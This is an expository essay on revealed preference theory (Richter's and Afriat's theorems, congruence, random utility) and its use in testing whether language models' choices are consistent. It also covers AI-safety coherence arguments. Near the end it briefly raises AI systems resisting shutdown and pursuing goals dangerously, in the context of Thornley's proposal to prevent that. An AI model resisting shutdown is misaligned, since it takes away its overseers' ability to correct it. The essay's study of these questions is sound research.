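A shopper with $2 buys (2,0) and later (0,2), both times at prices (1,1). The bundles cost the same, so neither is strictly revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. The strong axiom fails because two distinct bundles are revealed preferred to each other. For finite purchase data, the strong axiom holds exactly when the purchases fit a well-behaved utility function with a single best bundle on every budget. Any utility function that fits this shopper's purchases must make both bundles best on the same budget.

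With both utilities set to 0 and both λs set to 1, Afriat's construction gives the utility function a + b − 2, which makes (1,1) just as good as the two bundles the shopper bought. Afriat's theorem allows this, since the shopper may just not have bought (1,1) yet.

In Richter's framework we would know whether (1,1) was acceptable. If the chosen set contains only (2,0) and (0,2), an exact rationalization must rank (1,1) strictly below them. A complete preference can do this, but a concave utility function can't, because (1,1) is a mixture of the two. Richter's fruit shopper shows the same difference. Total weight weakly rationalizes every purchase, since the shopper always buys as much fruit as possible. It fails as an exact rationalization only because it doesn't explain why the shopper rejects apples when the prices are equal.

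According to Nishimura and colleagues, the main structural difference between the theorems is that Richter assumes we see every acceptable option, while Afriat assumes we see one of them and that more is better. The conditions in both theorems rule out cycles that contain a strict comparison, but the strict comparisons come from different evidence. For Richter, x is strictly better than y if the chooser accepted x and rejected y. For Afriat, x is strictly better than y if the shopper bought x when y was cheaper.

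Without either assumption, we have no strict comparisons, and total indifference again fits any data. If the options have no natural order of more and less, someone who records one pick from each menu therefore needs some other assumption about what the chooser must prefer.

### One framework for both theorems

Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, combine the theorems by adding a *dominance order*, a partial ranking that we assume every chooser respects. In shopping, for example, one bundle might dominate another if it contains at least as much of every good. Each link in a chain can then run from x to y either because the chooser accepted x when y was available or because x dominates y.

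Their version of Afriat's theorem requires that no chain lead from an option to something that strictly dominates it. This condition holds exactly when some complete preference respects the dominance order and weakly rationalizes the choices. In the example where GARP failed, the shopper bought (1,4) when (7,1) was affordable, and (7,1) dominates (4,1). The shopper also bought (4,1) when (1,7) was affordable. So a chain leads from (1,4) through (7,1) and (4,1) to (1,7), which strictly dominates (1,4).

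Their version of Richter's theorem adds the congruence axiom, applied to these longer chains, and gives an exact rationalization. If no option dominates any other, this version becomes Richter's original theorem, and the condition for weak rationalization rules out nothing. They give the example of a policymaker who chooses among positions on several issues and may have an ideal position, so more is not always better. We can test for an exact rationalization in this case, but we can't test for a weak one without further assumptions.

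A stronger dominance order makes the test stricter. Dziewulski and colleagues describe someone who buys claims that pay out in one of two equally likely states of the world. At prices (2,1), the person buys (1,0), which pays $1 in the first state. A single purchase cannot violate GARP. But the same money could have bought (0,2), which pays $2 with the same probability. If we assume that nobody prefers the worse gamble, this purchase violates the stricter test. That assumption is much weaker than expected utility theory, which requires people to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability.

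So far this framework gives us a ranking, which may have no best option on an infinite menu. To predict choices from new menus, we would like a continuous utility function, because it always has a maximum on a *compact* menu. For bundles of goods, a compact menu is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.

Nishimura and colleagues obtain such a function, for both weak and exact rationalization, when there are finitely many compact menus and each chosen set includes its limit points. The dominance order must also be preserved under limits, and the space of options must be reasonably well behaved, as the space of bundles is. Their proof replaces Szpilrajn's theorem with a result by Levin, which extends a continuous partial ranking to a complete one with a continuous utility function.

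With infinitely many purchases, GARP does not guarantee a continuous utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt an example by Philip Reny in which a shopper buys (1,0) at prices (1,1), although (0,1) costs the same. At prices (1,2), the shopper then buys the bundles (3/t, 1 − 2/t) for t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each costs more at these prices than any earlier bundle, so utility must keep rising from its level at (1,0). But the bundles approach (0,1), which is no better than (1,0), so utility must drop suddenly at the limit.

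Reny proved that GARP guarantees an increasing utility function even for infinite data, although the function may not be continuous. Nishimura and colleagues recover continuity in one infinite case, the *Engel curve*, which shows what a consumer buys at fixed prices as income varies over a range. If there are finitely many such curves and purchases do not jump as income changes, a continuous and strictly increasing utility function weakly rationalizes them if and only if GARP holds. Under the same conditions, such a function exactly rationalizes them if and only if the congruence axiom holds.

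## Reading an AI system's choices as utility maximization

Suppose we offer an AI system a series of menus, record every option it accepts, and find that the record satisfies the congruence axiom. By Richter's theorem, we can describe the system as if it always chose the best options according to a single ranking. If the record is finite, we can also represent that ranking with a utility function. Only the order of the function's values is meaningful, and we have evidence for that order only among the options we tested.

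Satisfying the congruence axiom is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, but the second requires the opposite, so no expected utility function explains both. A system that made both choices would still satisfy the congruence axiom, because the two menus have no gamble in common. No chain of choices connects them, and many rankings of the four gambles fit.

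Passing the test also doesn't show that the system has an internal goal. A program could pass by looking up each menu in a table of a consistent person's choices, without comparing any options.

Satisfying the congruence axiom also does not show that a system's ranking is a good one, since choices that follow a harmful formula would satisfy it too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to choose investments by a formula that rewards expected return and penalizes risk. They trained it once with almost no penalty for risk and once with a larger one, and the model's choices closely matched each target. Choices that follow either version of the formula satisfy the axiom.

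### Utility over whole histories

Some AI safety researchers have argued that highly capable systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, because otherwise they would waste things they value. They have also argued that such systems will pursue goals in ways that endanger people. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that maximizing utility does not imply pursuing goals, because all behaviour maximizes some utility function.

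Shah's construction starts from a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history of the world. We assign utility 1 to the action that the policy gives after each history, and 0 to every other action. Any policy therefore earns the highest possible utility at every step under the utility function built from it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes a utility function that rewards those twitches, but we can't conclude that it will seek money or power.

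We can derive the same result from Richter's theorem. Let each option be a pair (h, a), where h is the history and a is an action. The menu after h contains a pair (h, a) for each action a available then. Since each option includes its history, menus after different histories have no options in common.

If no two menus share an option, the congruence axiom holds automatically. Suppose the chooser accepts y from a menu B that contains another option x, and x is indirectly revealed preferred to y. The chain from x to y begins with a menu from which the chooser accepted x. Only B contains x, so the chooser accepted x from B, as the axiom requires. Shah's utility function rationalizes the choices by giving all the accepted options one value and all the rejected options a lower value.

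The same trick removes the three-pair cycle. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options, and likewise for y and z, we have six options on three menus that share no options, so no choices from them could violate the axiom.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shah that the construction works only because it uses a trivial notion of an outcome. Once we specify which resources an agent can run short of and what it can use them for, we can test the claim that it maximizes utility, even for a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases, but he was criticizing an argument that infers danger from intelligence alone, without these details.

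Grace instead starts from the agent's own preferences. Imagine an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. If the assistant really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, both it and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour, even though an observer can always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. Grace expects this pressure to make systems more goal-directed on average, although its strength is unknown. The argument is plausible, but it relies on facts about the assistant's preferences that we can't infer from its choices, and Richter's theorem uses only choices.

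If choices are our only evidence, the test can rule anything out only if we describe options independently of the menu, so that the same option can appear on several menus. We then have to justify how we describe them. Grace points out that an airline hasn't exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because being home after a visit is different from never having gone. But most people would want an assistant to ignore the order in which a menu lists its options. A language model that always picks the first option will look inconsistent if we call the options "tea" and "coffee", but consistent if we call them "first" and "second".

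The system may also read the menu differently from the tester. In an example from *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, and the AI suggests one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas model an AI that interprets the menu and picks its favourite option from that interpretation. They assume that adding options to the menu never removes any from the interpretation. Such an AI might take y from {x, y} and x from {x, y, z} because it overlooked x on the smaller menu. This violates the weak axiom even though the AI has a consistent ranking. Kops and Tsakas give a condition for a record of choices to fit some ranking and some interpretation of this kind. But several rankings may fit, so an AI can recommend everything a user would have chosen without sharing the user's preferences.

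### Preferences with gaps

An agent may also fail the test because it can't compare some of the options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Call the egg a, the album b, and the egg with an extra dollar a⁺. The agent prefers a⁺ to a but can't compare either with b. If it accepts any option that nothing else on the menu beats, it will make these choices:

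- c({a⁺, a}) = {a⁺}
- c({a⁺, b}) = {a⁺, b}
- c({a, b}) = {a, b}

Each pair appears on only one menu, so the weak axiom holds. But the agent accepted a when b was available, and b when a⁺ was available, so a is indirectly revealed preferred to a⁺. The congruence axiom therefore requires the agent to accept a from {a⁺, a}, but the agent rejects a. The traveller who could not compare Korea with Amsterdam or Brussels made the same three choices, and violated the weak axiom only because the record also included the menu of all three destinations.

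An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would satisfy the congruence axiom. The extra dollar would break the tie, so the agent would accept only a⁺ from {a⁺, b}, and a ranking with a⁺ on top and a and b tied below it would explain all its choices. Thornley uses this sensitivity to small improvements to distinguish indifference from a *preferential gap*, where the agent has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either.

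One argument that a capable agent would get rid of its gaps is that they can lose it money. An agent that holds a⁺ might swap it for b, since it doesn't prefer a⁺ to b, and then swap b for a, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up a⁺, it would keep b. This never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

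Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, derives expected utility from axioms about preferences over gambles, including completeness.

An agent following Thornley's policy accepts both a and b in a fresh choice between them, but only b if it has just given up a⁺, so its choices no longer depend on the menu alone. A tester must either start every trial afresh or include past offers in the description of the options, and including them makes the test easier to pass.

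A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness a reasonable assumption and objected to the title, since the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. This is partly a dispute about words, because Thornley accepts the theorems and denies only that they show that incomplete preferences put an agent at a disadvantage. *Why Not Subagents?* raises a more substantial objection by considering agents made up of smaller agents. The smaller agents can make contracts with one another that fill the gaps in the whole agent's preferences. On this view, agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by committing themselves in advance or modifying themselves.

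We can use Richter's theorem to check whether an agent's choices fit a complete preference, but not to predict whether capable agents' choices will fit one, so it can't settle this disagreement.

### When the same menu gets different answers

Richter's theorem also requires one chosen set for each menu, but a language model can give different answers to the same menu because it chooses at random. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and draws one according to those probabilities.

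None of the obvious ways to construct the set of chosen answers is satisfactory. If we include every answer that could occur, the set contains every available answer, since every token has positive probability, and total indifference explains the data. If we include only the answer from a single draw, one unlikely answer can create a violation of the congruence axiom. If we include only the most probable answer, we treat an answer chosen 51% of the time the same as one chosen 99% of the time.

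A *random utility model* allows for this variation. On each occasion the chooser has a random complete ranking without ties, with probabilities that do not depend on the menu, and picks the highest-ranked option available. McFadden and Richter characterized the choice probabilities that fit such a model when there are finitely many options. For every list of menus with one option named from each, repeats allowed, the probabilities of picking the named options must add up to no more than the largest number of those picks that any single ranking would make.

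Suppose Raiffa's Mr. Jones compares each pair of properties by cost, space or location alone, picking one of the three at random each time. The three rankings were A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so he chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A single ranking can be consistent with at most two of these three choices, and the probabilities add up to exactly two, so the condition holds. If each probability were 70%, the total would be 2.1 and no random utility model would fit.

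Jones's most frequent choices still form a cycle, so they violate the congruence axiom even though he uses a complete ranking every time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reverse can also happen. Suppose someone always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time. For each pair, they choose the option that comes first in the ranking x, y, z at least half the time. But the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 2.5, and random utility allows a total of at most 2.

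A language model's choices on a single prompt always fit a random utility model. Buchanan and Foster point out that drawing a token in the usual way is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. This is the *logit* model, which McFadden developed to study human choices. As with separate menus in Richter's theorem, the test can fail only when the same option appears in several prompts and we check whether its scores are consistent across them.

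### What tests of language models have found

Chen and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 that used budgets instead of menus. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they asked GPT-3.5 to divide money between two goods in problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 out of a maximum of 1 in every domain, and higher than for people in comparable experiments. But the test was an easy one, because the weak axiom implies the strong one when there are only two goods, so it could not find a cycle that the weak axiom misses. Andrews suggests that richer settings may be more demanding.

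Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. Each menu offered two investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the model replied with a single letter. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any bias towards a position. They then looked at triples of investments in which two choices implied a third. Eleven of the twelve models made the implied choice in at least 95.7% of these triples, and four of them always did. Claude 4.5 Haiku made it in 85.7%.

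The models were much less consistent in other ways. When both options were the same investment, seven models put an average of more than 99% of the probability on one of the two answer letters. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since either answer gives the same investment. It could matter when two investments are nearly equal, though, because the models might choose between them by position.

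Another test added a third investment with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. If a chooser always ranks such an investment last, adding it should not change how often the chooser picks each of the other two. But it changed the odds between the original two in every model. The change ranged from a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B to about 15 for Google's Gemma 4, or 0.920 and 0.122 on an index where 1 means no change. Such a change need not violate the congruence axiom, because the more probable option may stay the same.

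Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked five models to choose the morally worse of two situations. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The seven principles give 21 pairs. They used six groups of situations of differing severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. They switched off the models' reasoning and read the probabilities from the first token of each answer.

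In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles agreed with the more probable choice in every pair. If coin flips decided the 21 choices in a set, they would fit a ranking only about once in 416 tries, since only 7! of the 2²¹ possible results fit one. But only 8 sets fit a ranking when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%, and only 13 fit a random utility model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. Of its twelve sets, 10 passed the first test, 6 the second and 5 the third.

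The order of presentation mattered here too. Each model received each severity group in two orders, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's twelve probabilities for each pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a random utility model. All four rankings put violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. These rankings look stable, but none of the four models had followed its averaged ranking in any individual set, even though 36 sets had each yielded a ranking. The order may also partly reflect the examples, because human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than the disloyal acts in every group.

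Averaging over list orders can hide inconsistency, as it does for a model that always picks the first option listed. If we list x before y, y before z and z before x, its choices form a cycle. If we reverse each list, they form the opposite cycle. Averaged over both orders, it picks each option in a pair half the time, which fits both total indifference and random utility. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity scores also come from averages over two orders, so they are weaker evidence about the answers a user would get from one prompt.

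Models that reason before answering may choose more consistently. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested compliance with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness and transitivity, and found that these models complied more consistently than models that answered immediately. The results with reasoning switched off may understate how consistent a system would be in use. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off because they could not extract the probabilities they needed after a model had reasoned.

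### Using the axioms in evaluation and training

In a paper first written in February 2026 and revised that August, Andrews proposed that developers use if-and-only-if theorems like Richter's to evaluate and train AI systems. A developer would generate choice problems, collect a model's answers and measure how far they are from satisfying an axiom. Nobody would need to supply correct answers. If the model's answers satisfy the axiom, no further test of those answers could show that the model is irrational in the theorem's sense.

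For purchases, Andrews suggests a penalty of one minus the CCEI. This penalty can be zero even when GARP fails, if a cycle depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents this with probability one, if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that problem's prices and income. Developers should also reword the same problem and penalize inconsistent choices. But they should keep the model in one role throughout each batch of problems, since it may have different preferences when playing an economist than when playing a biotechnology expert.

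Andrews proposes a stricter test for expected utility, based on Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's condition on choices among investments that pay different amounts in different states of the world. A model that meets the condition chooses as if it had one set of probabilities for the states and one concave utility function for money. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model.

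Andrews acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Consistency doesn't restrict what a model pursues, so developers would still need other ways to train and evaluate its values. A model that always spent its whole budget on apples would have a penalty of zero, because it would be maximizing the quantity of apples. The axioms of expected utility also rule out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some developers might want in a cautious system. The test based on Echenique and Saito's condition covers only payments of money, not bundles of different goods.

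A penalty based on the congruence axiom would raise a similar question about completeness, because it would train a model to close its preferential gaps. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. A system with a gap between staying on and being switched off would not give up even a little to get one instead of the other.
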